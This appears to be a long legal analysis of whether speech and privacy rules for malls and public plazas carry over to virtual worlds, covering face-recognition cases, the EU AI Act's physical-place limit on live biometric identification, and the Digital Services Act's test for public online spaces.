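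The stadium ban decision of 2018 was a full ruling, and it concerned fairness more than speech. Police had stopped a teenage supporter of MSV Duisburg among a group of fans after trouble at a match, and he was banned from stadiums across Germany. The prosecutor later dropped the case. The Court held that private parties don't normally have to treat people equally. But if an organiser opens an event to a large public without regard to who they are, and exclusion seriously affects a person's part in social life, the organiser needs an objective reason for a ban and generally has to hear the person first. The fan still lost, because a well-founded fear of further trouble was reason enough, even without a conviction.

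A year later a far-right party, Der III. Weg ("The Third Way"), asked the Court to restore its Facebook page, which Facebook had blocked for hate speech shortly before the 2019 European election. The Court ordered Facebook to unblock the page until the election was over, because the party would otherwise lose an important way of reaching voters just before the vote. It left open how far fundamental rights bind a private network, but indicated that the answer could depend on how dominant the network is, how much users depend on it, and the interests of the operator and other users.

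In rulings from 2021, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, held that Facebook may enforce standards stricter than the criminal law, but must tell users when it removes a post and give them a chance to respond before it blocks their account. Under these rulings, the woman on the bench could demand reasons and a hearing from a large operator, but it is much less certain that she could demand to be let back in.

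### The threshold in *Appleby*

The European Court of Human Rights has been more cautious. In Washington, a new town in north-east England, a public corporation built a centre called the Galleries and later sold it to a private company. In 1998 Mary Appleby and other residents tried to collect signatures there against the council's plan to let a college build on a local playing field. The company refused permission, saying it stayed neutral on politics and religion.

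In *Appleby v. United Kingdom* (2003), the Court found no violation. The residents could still campaign in the old town centre, knock on doors and write to the local press, and the manager of one shop in the Galleries had even let them set up a stand inside. But the Court said the state may have to regulate the owner if a ban on entering property prevents any effective exercise of free expression or destroys the essence of the right. Its example was a town run entirely by a private body, as in *Marsh*.

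A duty under *Appleby* also falls on the state, so the speaker would have to sue a government for failing to protect her from the operator. She would probably lose, because the rest of the internet would still be available to her. The German test depends on how badly exclusion affects her social life, so it is easier to meet if all her colleagues gather only in one virtual world.

### Face recognition on private ground

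Winning a right to hand out leaflets does not stop the owner from using cameras, and none of the cases so far tested whether the owner could scan the crowd. Privacy regulators in three countries have had to consider that question, each time for private property that was open to anyone.

The King's Cross estate in London is a 67-acre district of offices, shops, homes and open squares around a railway station. Its developer, Argent, ran live face recognition there from May 2016 to March 2018. According to Research Live's *Facial recognition tech 'not currently used' at King's Cross*, the system used only two cameras. The *Financial Times* revealed the system in August 2019, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, opened an investigation.

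The Metropolitan Police at first denied involvement, then admitted giving the estate seven pictures of people it had arrested and charged, cautioned or formally warned. BBC News' *Met police admits it lacks records of King's Cross face matches* reports that the force had no record of whether the cameras ever matched any of the seven, or of any police action that followed. The British Transport Police had also supplied images. Argent kept data on matches for up to 30 days and discarded the rest immediately. At least two security officers checked each match, and one of them was often a police employee. To look for the people in the pictures, the system had to scan the face of everyone who walked past.

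ICO's *IC-389598-Z4N3* (2025) records that the ICO sent the estate a letter in 2019 and withheld part of the information when someone asked for a copy years later. Argent had already dropped its plan for a newer system. The ICO set out its general view in *The use of live facial recognition technology in public places* (2021). By then it had closed six investigations into planned or actual uses outside policing, without naming the organisations in its summary. All the organisations had stopped, so it took no further action. They had often failed to show that scanning everybody was necessary and proportionate, or to tell people about it. The ICO concluded that there is "a high bar" for lawful use in public places, which it defined as physical spaces outside the home, "whether publicly or privately owned". The opinion does not cover the online environment.

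Canada's case began in July 2018, when someone at a Calgary mall posted a picture on Reddit of a directory screen showing the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer". The mall belonged to Cadillac Fairview, one of North America's largest property companies, which had put hidden cameras in its digital directories at 12 malls. The cameras photographed people who came into view, and software converted each face into a string of numbers and estimated the person's age and sex. The company said it collected no personal information because the system deleted each photograph within milliseconds.

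Investigators from the federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators copied the supplier's database and found 5,061,324 of these strings, from an unknown number of people. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020) treats the strings as personal information because each can single out one face among many, even though there was no evidence that anyone had used them to identify shoppers. The supplier couldn't say why it had kept them.

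The regulators found that someone looking up a shoe shop on a mall map would not expect the map to measure their face. Because face data is sensitive, Cadillac Fairview needed express consent at the screen. A line about cameras and "demographic information" some 2,300 words into a 5,000-word privacy policy did not meet that requirement. When an investigator asked for the policy at a mall's service desk, the employee seemed confused. Cadillac Fairview disputed the findings but had already switched the system off. It deleted the data it didn't need for legal purposes, and the regulators closed the complaint as resolved, although the company refused to promise that it would ask for opt-in consent if it started again.

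In the same investigation, the regulators found that Cadillac Fairview did not need consent to track visitors' phones through its Wi-Fi, because the system could only place a device in a broad zone of the mall and nobody could practically link the device to a person. An operator of a virtual world would have trouble using that defence, since it knows exactly where each avatar stands and which account controls it.

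The Australian hardware chain Bunnings scanned the faces of everyone who entered 63 of its stores between November 2018 and November 2021, "likely hundreds of thousands of individuals" according to the *Bunnings determination* by the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator. The system compared each face with a list of people the company considered a risk, for example because of past violence. In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner found that Bunnings had collected sensitive information without consent, had not properly informed customers and had lacked adequate procedures.

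In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned the most important part of the Commissioner's decision on Bunnings. Australian law lets a company collect sensitive information without consent if it reasonably believes this is necessary to take appropriate action against unlawful activity. The Commissioner had thought the technology's weaknesses, such as people covering their faces, counted against that belief. According to *Bunnings v OAIC*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the tribunal thought Bunnings could reasonably hold that belief and gave weight to the near-instant deletion of faces that didn't match. It also took account of the shops, which are huge, have several exits and sell axes and drills.

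Although Bunnings won in part, the tribunal left in place the findings against it on notice and procedures. It also rejected the argument that turning a face into numbers isn't collecting it, which Cadillac Fairview had tried in Canada. The Commissioner did not appeal, but told retailers in the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* to treat the ruling as a case study, not "a green light". The tribunal is due to hear a similar case about the discount chain Kmart in early 2027.

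None of these regulators excused an owner because the land was private. The ICO's definition of public space doesn't depend on ownership, and the Canadian regulators asked what shoppers would expect without considering whether a mall is more like a public or a private place. The EU AI Act's rules on police face recognition also apply regardless of who owns the space. But ownership did matter in two ways. It helped determine which rules applied, because British police work under a different part of data protection law from private landowners. King's Cross was awkward partly because the police and the landowner had mixed their systems. In Australia, Bunnings' position as owner strengthened the case for scanning, because it could argue that it was protecting its own staff and customers.

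### Taking the mall online

Californian courts have not extended *PruneYard* to websites. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2017), the data company hiQ relied on the ruling after LinkedIn blocked it from copying public profiles. Judge Edward Chen noted that no court had expressly applied the rule to the internet and doubted that it could apply there in full. In 2018 a Californian judge dismissed a suit by Charles Johnson, whom Twitter had permanently banned, reasoning that Twitter's invitation to the public is limited because users must accept its rules. In 2019 another Californian judge rejected PragerU's claim, which also relied on the state constitution.

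That last reason would also have defeated the claim in *PruneYard*, since the mall had rules too, including a ban on petitions. Deciding what corresponds to the mall is harder. If the internet is the mall and each platform is a shop, *PruneYard* doesn't cover the platforms, because Californian courts apply it to common areas and not to individual shops. If a virtual world is itself the mall, its plaza fits the *Ralphs* test surprisingly well, since the operator furnished it to make people linger. No Californian appeal court appears to have ruled on a virtual world of this kind.

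*Assembly and Expression in Extended Reality* (Hine, Cowls and Floridi, 2025) suggests a different way to decide, combining two ideas from American law with a scale of embodiment, meaning how far a person is bodily present in the experience. The first idea is the public function doctrine from *Marsh*. The second is "fair procedure", under which some private bodies must give a person a basic hearing before doing something drastic such as expelling them. The more embodied the users are, the closer their rights come to the equivalent rights in the physical world, and the more an operator has to do to respect them.

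On this approach, the operator of a social network where people post text has only basic duties. An operator whose users wear headsets has heavier duties, which depend on what it does to those users. If it switches off an augmented reality filter that guides protesters through a city, they are inconvenienced but can still gather, so an appeal to the company is probably enough. If its software stops avatars from gathering at all, Hine and colleagues think a court may have to deal with it. They compare using code to disperse a virtual crowd and silence its speaker to using state force.

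There is some evidence that people treat virtual worlds as places to assemble. In 2023, users of Meta's Horizon Worlds held a protest there because they thought Meta was favouring its own events over theirs. One said it was his first protest, because he had been too afraid for his safety to attend a physical one.

Hine and colleagues offer this as a guide to what operators ought to do, independent of any country's law. It would be hard to apply as a legal test. Some people in a virtual plaza wear headsets while others watch on a laptop, so the operator might owe different duties to two people in the same conversation. Embodiment also strengthens the case for moderation, because abuse from someone who seems to be standing next to you is worse than abuse in a comment thread. Hine and colleagues accept this, and suggest that immersive worlds may justify fewer limits on assembly than physical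 places but more limits on expression. The German factors, dominance and dependence, seem a better measure of what a speaker loses. A speaker whose whole union meets on a flat-screen game is hurt more by a ban from it than by losing a headset app she opens twice a year.

The other proposal relies on premises liability rather than speech law. Premises liability is the part of accident law that requires whoever controls a property to take reasonable care of visitors, sometimes including protecting them from crimes that other visitors are likely to commit. A hotel that knows about repeated attacks in its car park may have to pay the next victim if it did nothing. Putnam and Martin (2025) argue in *Everything New is Old Again* that courts should treat virtual worlds the same way. People who commit fraud or sexual abuse there are often anonymous and leave within minutes, so victims have nobody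 to sue except the company that built the virtual world.

The main legal obstacle is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating online services as the publisher of what their users post. Putnam and Martin argue that a suit over a dangerous place isn't a suit over published content. They would limit liability to harm that is foreseeable, preventable and egregious, and they accept that some precautions cost too much to be reasonable. Courts would still have to decide whether harassment by voice and avatar is "content", and defendants would argue strongly that it is.

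This proposal could make surveillance worse. Premises law holds owners liable partly because they know more about the dangers than visitors do, and it can also hold them liable for dangers they should have known about. An operator that expects such suits has a good reason to record every conversation and analyze it with software. The speaker on the bench might then be safer from harassment but more thoroughly monitored. The need to protect staff and customers similarly helped Bunnings justify scanning every face at the door. A court that adopted the proposal would have to decide how much monitoring counts as reasonable care.

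### Objections to the comparison

New York can get public plazas from developers because it can let them build extra floor space in return. Virtual world operators don't need a city's permission to add space, so a city has nothing to trade. The closest media equivalent is the cable franchise in *Halleck*, but even that arrangement did not bind the nonprofit running the channels to the First Amendment. Section 230 gives operators valuable legal protection, but Congress did not require them to keep a space open to the public in return. Congress could add that condition, as a legislature could with a subsidy or public contract, but the duty would then come from the condition, not from any likeness to a plaza.

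It is also easier to leave an online space than a mall, but, as with the company town argument, this matters less when one operator holds the whole audience. Being able to leave also matters less for surveillance, because leaving does not erase the recordings the operator already has. The Canadian regulators did not suggest that shoppers who disliked the cameras should have gone to another mall.

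The objection most likely to succeed in an American court is that operators have speech rights of their own. The owner in *PruneYard* never claimed to express anything through his choice of visitors, and the *Moody* majority relied on that difference to distinguish the mall from a curated feed. An operator that rents space to anyone who turns up resembles the mall owner, and would struggle to show that a visitor's speech interferes with any message of its own. Even if an operator won the right to choose who speaks, that right would not obviously entitle it to keep recordings of the audience.

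## Surveillance rules that apply only in physical places

Many laws that restrict surveillance directly apply only in certain kinds of place, and their drafters must decide whether a "place" has to be physical. The EU AI Act's ban on live identification by police applies only in physical places, so it covers shopping malls but not virtual worlds.

### How the AI Act defines a publicly accessible space

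Article 3(44) of the Act defines a publicly accessible space as a "publicly or privately owned physical place accessible to an undetermined number" of people, regardless of entry conditions or capacity limits. The place must be physical, but its ownership and access conditions, which lawyers argued about for decades in the American mall cases, are irrelevant.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply this definition to everyday examples. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but regulators are likely to use them as a starting point.

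A place is publicly accessible if strangers can meet its conditions for entry without being individually selected. A concert venue that charges for entry is publicly accessible because anyone can buy a ticket. So is a trade fair aimed at people over 50, since nobody can say in advance which people over 50 will come. An office that opens only with a badge normally isn't, because the employer has chosen who gets one.

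A place's status can also change during the day. A park inside a gated residence is publicly accessible only during its public opening hours. An unlocked gate doesn't make a fenced group of houses public, and a sign restricting access counts against public status even if the door is open. An airport's common areas are publicly accessible, but its border control area is not.

Nearly all of this would carry over to a virtual world. Under Recital 19, reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a space can be public even if entry requires "prior registration", and creating a free account is a form of registration. An instance that only invited people can enter would not be public, like the badge office. If its host opened it to everyone on Friday evenings, it would be public during those hours, like the park. If a stranger got in through a link the host forgot to protect, it would still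 not be public, like the houses behind the unlocked gate.

The guidelines nevertheless follow the recital in excluding online spaces, such as chat rooms, social media and online platforms, because they "do not constitute a physical space". The exclusion follows from the definition, but neither text gives a policy reason for limiting the definition to physical spaces.

### Five conditions, four of which a virtual plaza can meet

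The European Commission lists a fifth condition for the ban in Article 5(1)(h), which is that somebody must use the system. This is in addition to the four already described (remote biometric identification, real time, a publicly accessible space and a law enforcement purpose). The ban doesn't cover making or selling such a system.

Suppose police in an EU country think some of the people who gather round the bench plan to break into the warehouse. They run software that compares every voice in the plaza's live audio with recordings from past arrests. They meet the condition about use as soon as they switch it on.

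The software also carries out remote biometric identification. The Act lists voice, eye movement, gait and posture among the features that can identify someone, and microphones and headsets can capture several of these. The arrest recordings serve as the reference database, and the people in the plaza aren't actively involved. The Commission thinks that telling people about cameras does not make them actively involved, because they would have to step up to a sensor consciously. A banner over the plaza's entrance announcing the voice software would therefore not make visitors actively involved either. Logging in by voice is different, because the system only checks that you are who you claim to be.

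Whether a system works in real time depends on the delay. The Act doesn't say how long is too long, but the Commission treats a delay as significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the system captured the data. Software that screens visitors as they arrive at a concert works in real time, but not when the police run footage through it after an incident. In the plaza, matching voices while people are still talking would be real-time identification, but processing a recording the next morning would not.

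The law enforcement condition covers the police and anyone acting on their behalf, meaning anyone the police supervise and instruct on all major aspects of the task. A shopping mall that uses live face recognition to find shoplifters for its own purposes falls outside the ban, but it is covered if the police entrusted it with the task. Likewise, a platform operator acts for itself when it compares voices to keep out users it has banned, but it meets the condition if it checks voices against a police list under police direction.

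That leaves the space, and the plaza fails there only because it isn't physical. The consequences are easiest to see if the same woman gives the same talk in a square opposite the warehouse, and the police run the same software from a van with a microphone. The Act prohibits this unless one of three exceptions applies:

- a targeted search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
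- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in a listed serious crime, such as murder or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, the country must have passed a law allowing such use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. A planned break-in would not qualify unless it amounted to one of the listed crimes. In one of the Commission's examples, police use live face recognition for a weekend to catch a burglar. They have a description of the suspect and search only one neighbourhood, but the use is unlawful because burglary is not on the list.

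The police need no exception in the virtual plaza, because the ban does not apply there. The Act's definition of remote biometric identification doesn't mention place, so the voice software would still count as a high-risk system, subject to duties whose start the EU postponed in 2026. The strict necessity rule in the directive on police data also still applies. These rules may well stop the police in a given case, but they leave room for argument about necessity, which the ban mostly doesn't in the physical square.

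The word "physical" is also hard to apply because everyone in a virtual world has a body somewhere. A speaker at home is in a private place, but if she is wearing a headset in a virtual reality arcade, she is in a publicly accessible space under Article 3(44), and the police software is identifying somebody who is physically there. Her lawyer could argue that the ban protects her but not the friend beside her on the virtual bench, who logged in from a kitchen. The Commission does not deal with this case. A court would probably ask which space the police were monitoring rather than where each user was sitting, because otherwise the ban would depend on facts the police can't see. The ban does apply if the police use a headset's outward-facing cameras to identify passers-by in a real street, because the street is a physical space.

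### A workplace can be virtual

The Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It does not define "workplace", but the European Commission interprets the term as any "physical or virtual space" where people carry out tasks for an employer or other organisation. An employer therefore may not use software that infers a team's mood from faces and voices on a video call. The ban also covers online teaching. A university may use eye tracking in an online exam to see where students look, but not to detect how anxious they are.

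The two bans can therefore have opposite results in the same virtual room. If a company holds its staff meeting in an instance of the plaza, it may not run software that infers which employees are angry, but police software that identifies the same employees live by their voices falls outside the other ban. Protection from emotion software also depends on a person's role. The Commission explains that a supermarket may not track its employees' happiness, but that the ban doesn't stop it from using cameras to spot customers who seem about to commit a robbery. In the plaza, the ban would protect a paid host who greets visitors, but not the woman on the bench unless she was there for work.

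The legislators defined a "publicly accessible space" as a physical place but left "workplace" undefined. The Commission added the words "or virtual" when it interpreted "workplace" in its guidelines, which it issued after the Act became law. This difference in wording therefore doesn't establish that the legislators considered virtual spaces and chose to protect workers there but not the public.

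Still, the contrast shows that the Act's general design does not confine its bans to the physical world. The two rules' purposes also explain some of the difference. The ban on emotion software at work addresses employers' power over staff, which is the same on a video call as in an office. The police ban addresses a fear of constant surveillance, which the legislators seem to have pictured as cameras in streets and stations.

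### Did anyone propose covering online spaces?

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 already limited the definition to a "physical place", and a recital excluded online spaces for the same reason the Act gives now.

Two months later, the EDPB, the board of Europe's national privacy regulators, and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, called for a broader ban in a joint opinion (EDPB and EDPS, 2021). They wanted to prohibit automated recognition of people in publicly accessible spaces "in any context", whether by face, gait, voice, keystrokes or other signals. They said that, for consistency, the Act should also prohibit large-scale remote identification in online spaces, because they could not see how the practice would ever be necessary and proportionate.

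The idea was raised in the first months, but it took up one sentence of the opinion, and the surrounding arguments were about stations, airports and street protests. The regulators were probably thinking more of face search engines such as Clearview than of virtual worlds. The final Act addressed part of that concern by banning the untargeted scraping of face images to build recognition databases.

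Most of the campaigning was about who could use the technology in physical places. EDRi (2021), a European network of digital rights groups, asked for a ban on remote identification in publicly accessible spaces for any purpose. The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. Under Parliament's amendments, as listed in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023), the ban on live identification in publicly accessible spaces would have applied to everyone, not just the police. Parliament also wanted to ban identification from recordings, except in prosecutions of serious crimes with a judge's authorisation.

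Parliament tried to extend the ban beyond law enforcement and real-time use, but kept the limit to publicly accessible spaces. Both extensions failed in the negotiations, so the final ban covers only live use by law enforcement. With so much in dispute about physical spaces, it isn't surprising that the regulators' sentence about online spaces was not taken up. There is little sign that the legislators considered covering virtual worlds and decided against it.

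### Other rules tied to places

Other laws also refer to public places, with varying legal effects. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to assess the risks in writing before it starts processing personal data in a way that is likely to be high-risk for people. Article 35(3)(c) gives as an example the systematic monitoring of "a publicly accessible area on a large scale". The GDPR doesn't define that phrase, and the provision doesn't use the word "physical". But the related recital mentions optical devices, meaning cameras, and guidance that EU regulators adopted in 2017 illustrates the phrase with a piazza, a shopping centre, a street, a market place, a train station and a public library.

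An operator could argue that its plaza is not an "area" in this sense, but it would gain little, because monitoring such an area is only one example of what the general duty covers. The duty applies to any processing likely to be high-risk, and software that transcribes and scores every conversation in a crowd of strangers would almost certainly qualify. Under the AI Act, however, the ban applies only in certain places, so an operator or police force that shows its space is not one of them avoids the ban altogether.

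Portland, Oregon, has one of the strictest local rules, which since January 2021 has barred private businesses from using face recognition in places of public accommodation within the city. The ordinance defines these as any "place or service" that offers goods, lodging, amusement and the like to the public. "Service" could be read to include a website, but the ordinance applies only within the city, which makes that reading awkward, and it exempts automatic face detection in social media applications. A virtual reality arcade in Portland therefore can't use face recognition on customers at the door, but the rule probably doesn't cover the virtual worlds they enter through its headsets.

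Since July 2021, New York City has required shops, restaurants and entertainment venues that collect customers' biometric identifiers to post a clear sign near every customer entrance. The law prohibits selling the data but not collecting it. Madison Square Garden became notorious for using face recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing its owner, and the law requires only a sign for this. A virtual concert hall has no physical entrance, and the law's examples of entertainment venues are theatres, stadiums, museums and other physical attractions.

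China has both general rules on facial recognition and rules specific to public places. The Measures for the Security Management of the Application of Facial Recognition Technology, in force since June 2025, set duties for anyone who uses the technology to process face data in China, such as informing people and assessing the impact beforehand. Organisations may not make face recognition the only way to verify identity if another method would achieve the same purpose. Stricter rules apply in public places, where equipment must be necessary for public security and have prominent signs. Nobody may install it in private areas such as hotel rooms, changing rooms or toilets.

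An operator in China that asks users to log in with their faces would have to follow the general duties, wherever the users are. The rules on public places would not obviously apply to its virtual plaza, because they regulate installed equipment. The same is true of New York's sign requirement. Rules about data apply wherever the data goes, while rules about doors and cameras are easy to enforce in a building but hard to apply to a server.

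### Arguments for a physical limit

One argument for applying some surveillance rules only in physical places is that people can't avoid those places. Someone who needs to get to work or see a doctor has to cross a street or a station, usually with their face visible. A user who dislikes surveillance in a virtual world can log off, use another service or, in some worlds, disguise their voice. Identifying people in the street also takes away the anonymity they used to have there by default. Online users have usually given the operator an account name, and often payment card details, which the police can request to find out who an avatar is.

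The legislators' reasons also fit physical places better in one respect. The recital that explains the ban mentions the immediate effect of live identification and the limited chance to check or correct a result. In a square, a false match can get the wrong person arrested within minutes. Police can't arrest anyone inside a virtual plaza, so there is normally time to check a match before an arrest.

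A ban on identification in "online spaces" would also be hard to draft. The regulators' wording could cover police searching the web for a missing child's face or comparing voices in extremist videos. Legislators could add exceptions, but they would need many more than the current three.

### Arguments against it

The fear that live identification will keep people away from demonstrations applies as much to the crowd around the bench as to a crowd in a square. It may apply more strongly to some of them, such as the first-time protester, because live identification would remove much of the safety that drew that person to Horizon Worlds.

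The police can request account records, but live matching operates on a larger scale. A request usually starts with an avatar that has attracted suspicion, while live matching searches everyone present for suspects. The EDPB and EDPS objected to this in physical places because the system processes data about an indiscriminate number of people in order to identify a few. Identification is also cheaper in a virtual world. A city has to buy and install cameras, and people can see the van or pole that carries them. The operator's servers already carry every voice, so a connection to that stream would be enough, and nobody in the plaza would notice it.

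The argument that users can log off is reasonable for a casual user but weak for someone whose workmates organise in only one virtual world. As with free speech, a lot depends on how easily people could replace the space.

The case for limiting the rules to physical places seems convincing for the web in general but weak for virtual worlds. A broad online ban would catch too much ordinary police work with images and recordings. A narrower ban could cover live identification in shared spaces where people meet in real time, and the existing conditions on access would mostly be enough to distinguish an open plaza from a private instance. The drafters had little reason to write such a rule in 2021, though omitting it would have been strange if they had been thinking about crowds of avatars with real voices.

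### How the ban could change

The Act requires the Commission to assess each year whether the list of prohibited practices needs amending. The report on the first assessment, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), was published in May. It says a new prohibition should be proposed only if a new or emerging practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights, the current list doesn't cover it, and other EU laws leave a gap. The Commission can add certain uses to the Act's high-risk list on its own, but only Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can change the prohibitions.

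For that first review the Commission consulted the member states, most of which saw no need for change so soon. It also received 547 responses to a public consultation, and slightly more than a tenth of them proposed new prohibitions. Many of the suggestions on biometrics concerned emotion recognition. The Commission also went through 3,791 incidents from a database that the OECD compiles from public sources, mostly news coverage. The practices it marked for further monitoring do not include live identification in online spaces.

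The Commission identified a potential gap around AI-made intimate images and child abuse material, and the amendment of July 2026 closed it. The new ban took effect on 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. So the list of banned practices can grow quickly when there are many known victims and broad political support.

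A ban on live identification in virtual worlds would be harder to justify. The Commission would ask whether data protection law already deals with the problem, and police forces would answer that the strict necessity rule does. Evidence would also be harder to gather. News reports are a good source on fake nude images because victims see the images and complain. People whose voices the police secretly match in a virtual plaza won't know it happened, so a lack of reported incidents would be little evidence that the practice is rare.

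The next assessment is due in 2026. Member states worried about the gap can act sooner under Article 5(5), which lets them pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification and, unlike the ban, does not mention physical places.

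## How the law tells an open online space from a closed one

Many rules have no physical limit, and whoever applies them online has to decide whether a space without walls is open or closed. Most of the tests look at how people get in. Suppose the operator of our virtual world lets anyone who hosts an instance choose between four access conditions:

- a password, which the host gives to people they pick;
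- a free account, which the system grants to anyone who asks;
- an invite link, which admits whoever clicks on it;
- approval, where the host accepts or refuses each request.

The choice among the four settings can affect who may lawfully read, record or punish what people say in the space.

### Admission under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets duties for companies that carry or store other people's content. It places heavier duties on "online platforms", services that store information at a user's request and also disseminate it to the public. Article 3(k) defines dissemination to the public as making information available to a potentially unlimited number of third parties at the request of the person who provided it.

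Under Recital 14, information is public if users of the service in general can easily reach it without further action by the person who posted it, even if nobody ever looks. It is still public if people have to register, as long as the system admits them automatically, but not if access depends on "a human decision or selection". So a notice that the woman on the bench pins up in the open plaza is public, but it wouldn't be if she pinned it up in an instance where the host approves each visitor. The AI Act treats tickets and registration in much the same way, but only for physical places.

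The label gets her something useful. Any hosting service must give reasons when it removes a user's content. An online platform must also run a complaints system and can't leave the decisions entirely to software, so if a moderation agent takes down her notice, she can have a person look at it again. (Small companies are mostly exempt.)

The test fits notices better than speech. To count as an online platform, a service must first store information at a user's request and then disseminate it to the public. The operator's servers relay a speaker's voice to 200 headsets, and if the operator keeps a transcript, it does so for its own purposes, not at her request. The Act's recitals list internet telephony among the "mere conduit" services, which only transmit. On that view, the plaza could be an online platform for the notices on its walls and something like a telephone company for speech, since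 the Act applies to each service separately.

The AI Act expressly disregards capacity limits, but the Digital Services Act doesn't mention them, so their effect under that Act is unclear. An instance capped at 200 avatars doesn't have a "potentially unlimited" audience at any one moment. A regulator would probably reply that anyone can take a vacant place and that a posted notice stays up for later visitors. That reply is weaker for a speech that only the people present can hear.

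### Large groups with an invite link

The main dispute about recital 14 concerns messaging apps. In 2025 ACM, the regulator that enforces the Act in the Netherlands, asked students at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law for advice. The resulting paper, *Group Chats, Public Platforms?* (Tona, Beckers and van de Geer, 2025), does not represent ACM's views. It sets out a strict and a functional reading of the recital.

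Under the strict reading, whether an online space is public depends on how the service is built. A group chat is private as long as its administrator controls membership, however large it grows. Posting the invite link on a public website doesn't change this, because the operator's duties shouldn't depend on what users do. Supporters of this reading want to keep messaging confidential.

Under the functional reading, the test is whether strangers can reach the content in practice. Its supporters argue that it would be odd to regulate a forum with a few hundred users but not a Telegram group, which may have 200,000 members. They also cite the drafting history, in which the Commission warned in its 2020 proposal that the ability to create groups doesn't in itself make a service private, and Denmark raised concerns in 2021 about extremists reaching large audiences through apparently closed groups.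 The final text mentions "public groups or open channels" as possible platforms.

Tona and colleagues apply both readings to real services:

| Group | Strict reading | Functional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram group, members added by hand | Not a platform | Possibly a platform |
| Telegram group, link shared publicly | Not a platform | Platform |
| WhatsApp group of up to 1,024, with link | Not a platform | Not a platform |
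| Messenger community chat of up to 5,000 | Not a platform | Borderline |

WhatsApp groups are excluded on both readings because, in the paper's analysis, WhatsApp stores messages only until it has delivered them, so it isn't hosting anything. In *Notitie rondetafelgesprek illegale inhoud op Telegram*, a note for a Dutch round table, Eskens (2024) considered it almost certain that Telegram's various functions are hosting services, but found their legal classification uncertain.

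For groups with a public invite link, the functional reading also fits the recital's wording better. The recital's exclusion for private messaging covers a finite number of people "determined by the sender of the communication". An administrator who creates a public link lets people join without selecting them, and someone posting to 200,000 members hasn't determined who they are.

The functional reading goes beyond the text when a human approves each member but never refuses anyone. Tona and colleagues argue that approval should count only if it actually restricts who can join. That test suits the purpose of the Act, but it is hard to apply, because an operator needs to know its duties in advance and can't easily tell a careful administrator from one who accepts everybody. The test also reduces privacy, because somebody has to study closed groups to find out which ones work like public ones.

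They also draw on copyright law, where the EU's Court of Justice has long decided what counts as communication "to the public". The court treated the changing guests of a hotel as a public, but not the patients in a dentist's waiting room. The comparison helps with the idea of a changing audience. But copyright sets a low threshold for what counts as a public so that authors get paid, which is a poor reason to use the same threshold when people's private messages are at stake.

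Neither reading works well when software chooses whom to admit. Suppose a host hands admissions to an AI agent that interviews every applicant and rejects nine out of ten. No human decides who gets in, so the instance is public under the recital's wording, although it is harder to enter than most groups with a human administrator. The drafters seem to have assumed that automatic admission means admitting everyone.

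### Telegram, WhatsApp and Roblox

The European Commission has not chosen between the two readings. Virkkunen (2025), the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told the European Parliament in a written answer that how Telegram's groups are classified depends on the Act's articles on scope and definitions, "as clarified in" five recitals. Those recitals do not include Recital 14. She left supervision to Belgium, where Telegram has its legal representative.

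The classification also matters because a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU becomes "very large", with extra duties and supervision by the Commission. In its *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act*, Telegram accepts only that some "non-essential elements" of its service may be online platforms, and puts their audience in February 2026 at significantly below the threshold. Telegram calculates that figure itself, and the result depends on which groups it counts as public. The service was still missing from the European Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* on 6 November 2026. In an open letter described in AI Forensics' *Networks of Abuse, No Accountability*, the group and more than 80 other organisations ask the Commission to designate Telegram and set clear criteria for "semi-public spaces" in messaging apps.

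Telegram already uses the distinction to decide what its software monitors. Its guidance describes a mix of AI and human moderation for public content, so whether a group is public affects how closely Telegram monitors it, whatever a regulator later decides about Telegram's duties.

The law treats WhatsApp in two parts. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (January 2026) calls it a hybrid service. Its Channels feature, which broadcasts to anyone who follows, is an online platform and had passed the threshold for that designation. Private messages and calls remain excluded.

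If an operator can't separate its users, the European Commission may count all of them. In *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the online fashion shop could not show which visitors had seen listings from outside sellers and which had seen only its own goods, so the EU's General Court let the Commission treat all its visitors as users of the platform.

The designation closest to our plaza came on 31 August 2026, when the Commission named Roblox, an online world where people play games built by other users. Roblox only just passed the threshold, with 46.6 million monthly users in the EU. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* calls it the first dedicated gaming platform on the list. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, Roblox was designated because it lets users disseminate third-party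 content to the public.

A virtual world can be public under the Digital Services Act even though the AI Act's ban on live identification by police doesn't cover it. The Commission's reasoning applies to the games that users publish on Roblox, but it doesn't settle whether conversations inside those games are public.

Roblox has until January 2027 to assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to minors. The easiest way to show progress may be to use more software to monitor more conversations. The Act forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor, but an operator can still decide that monitoring is safest.

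### Restricted pages in the United States

Two American statutes of 1986 use a similar test for a different purpose. The amended Wiretap Act restricts intercepting communications in transit, and the Stored Communications Act restricts unauthorised access to them in storage. Neither protects electronic communications on a system set up to make them "readily accessible to the general public".

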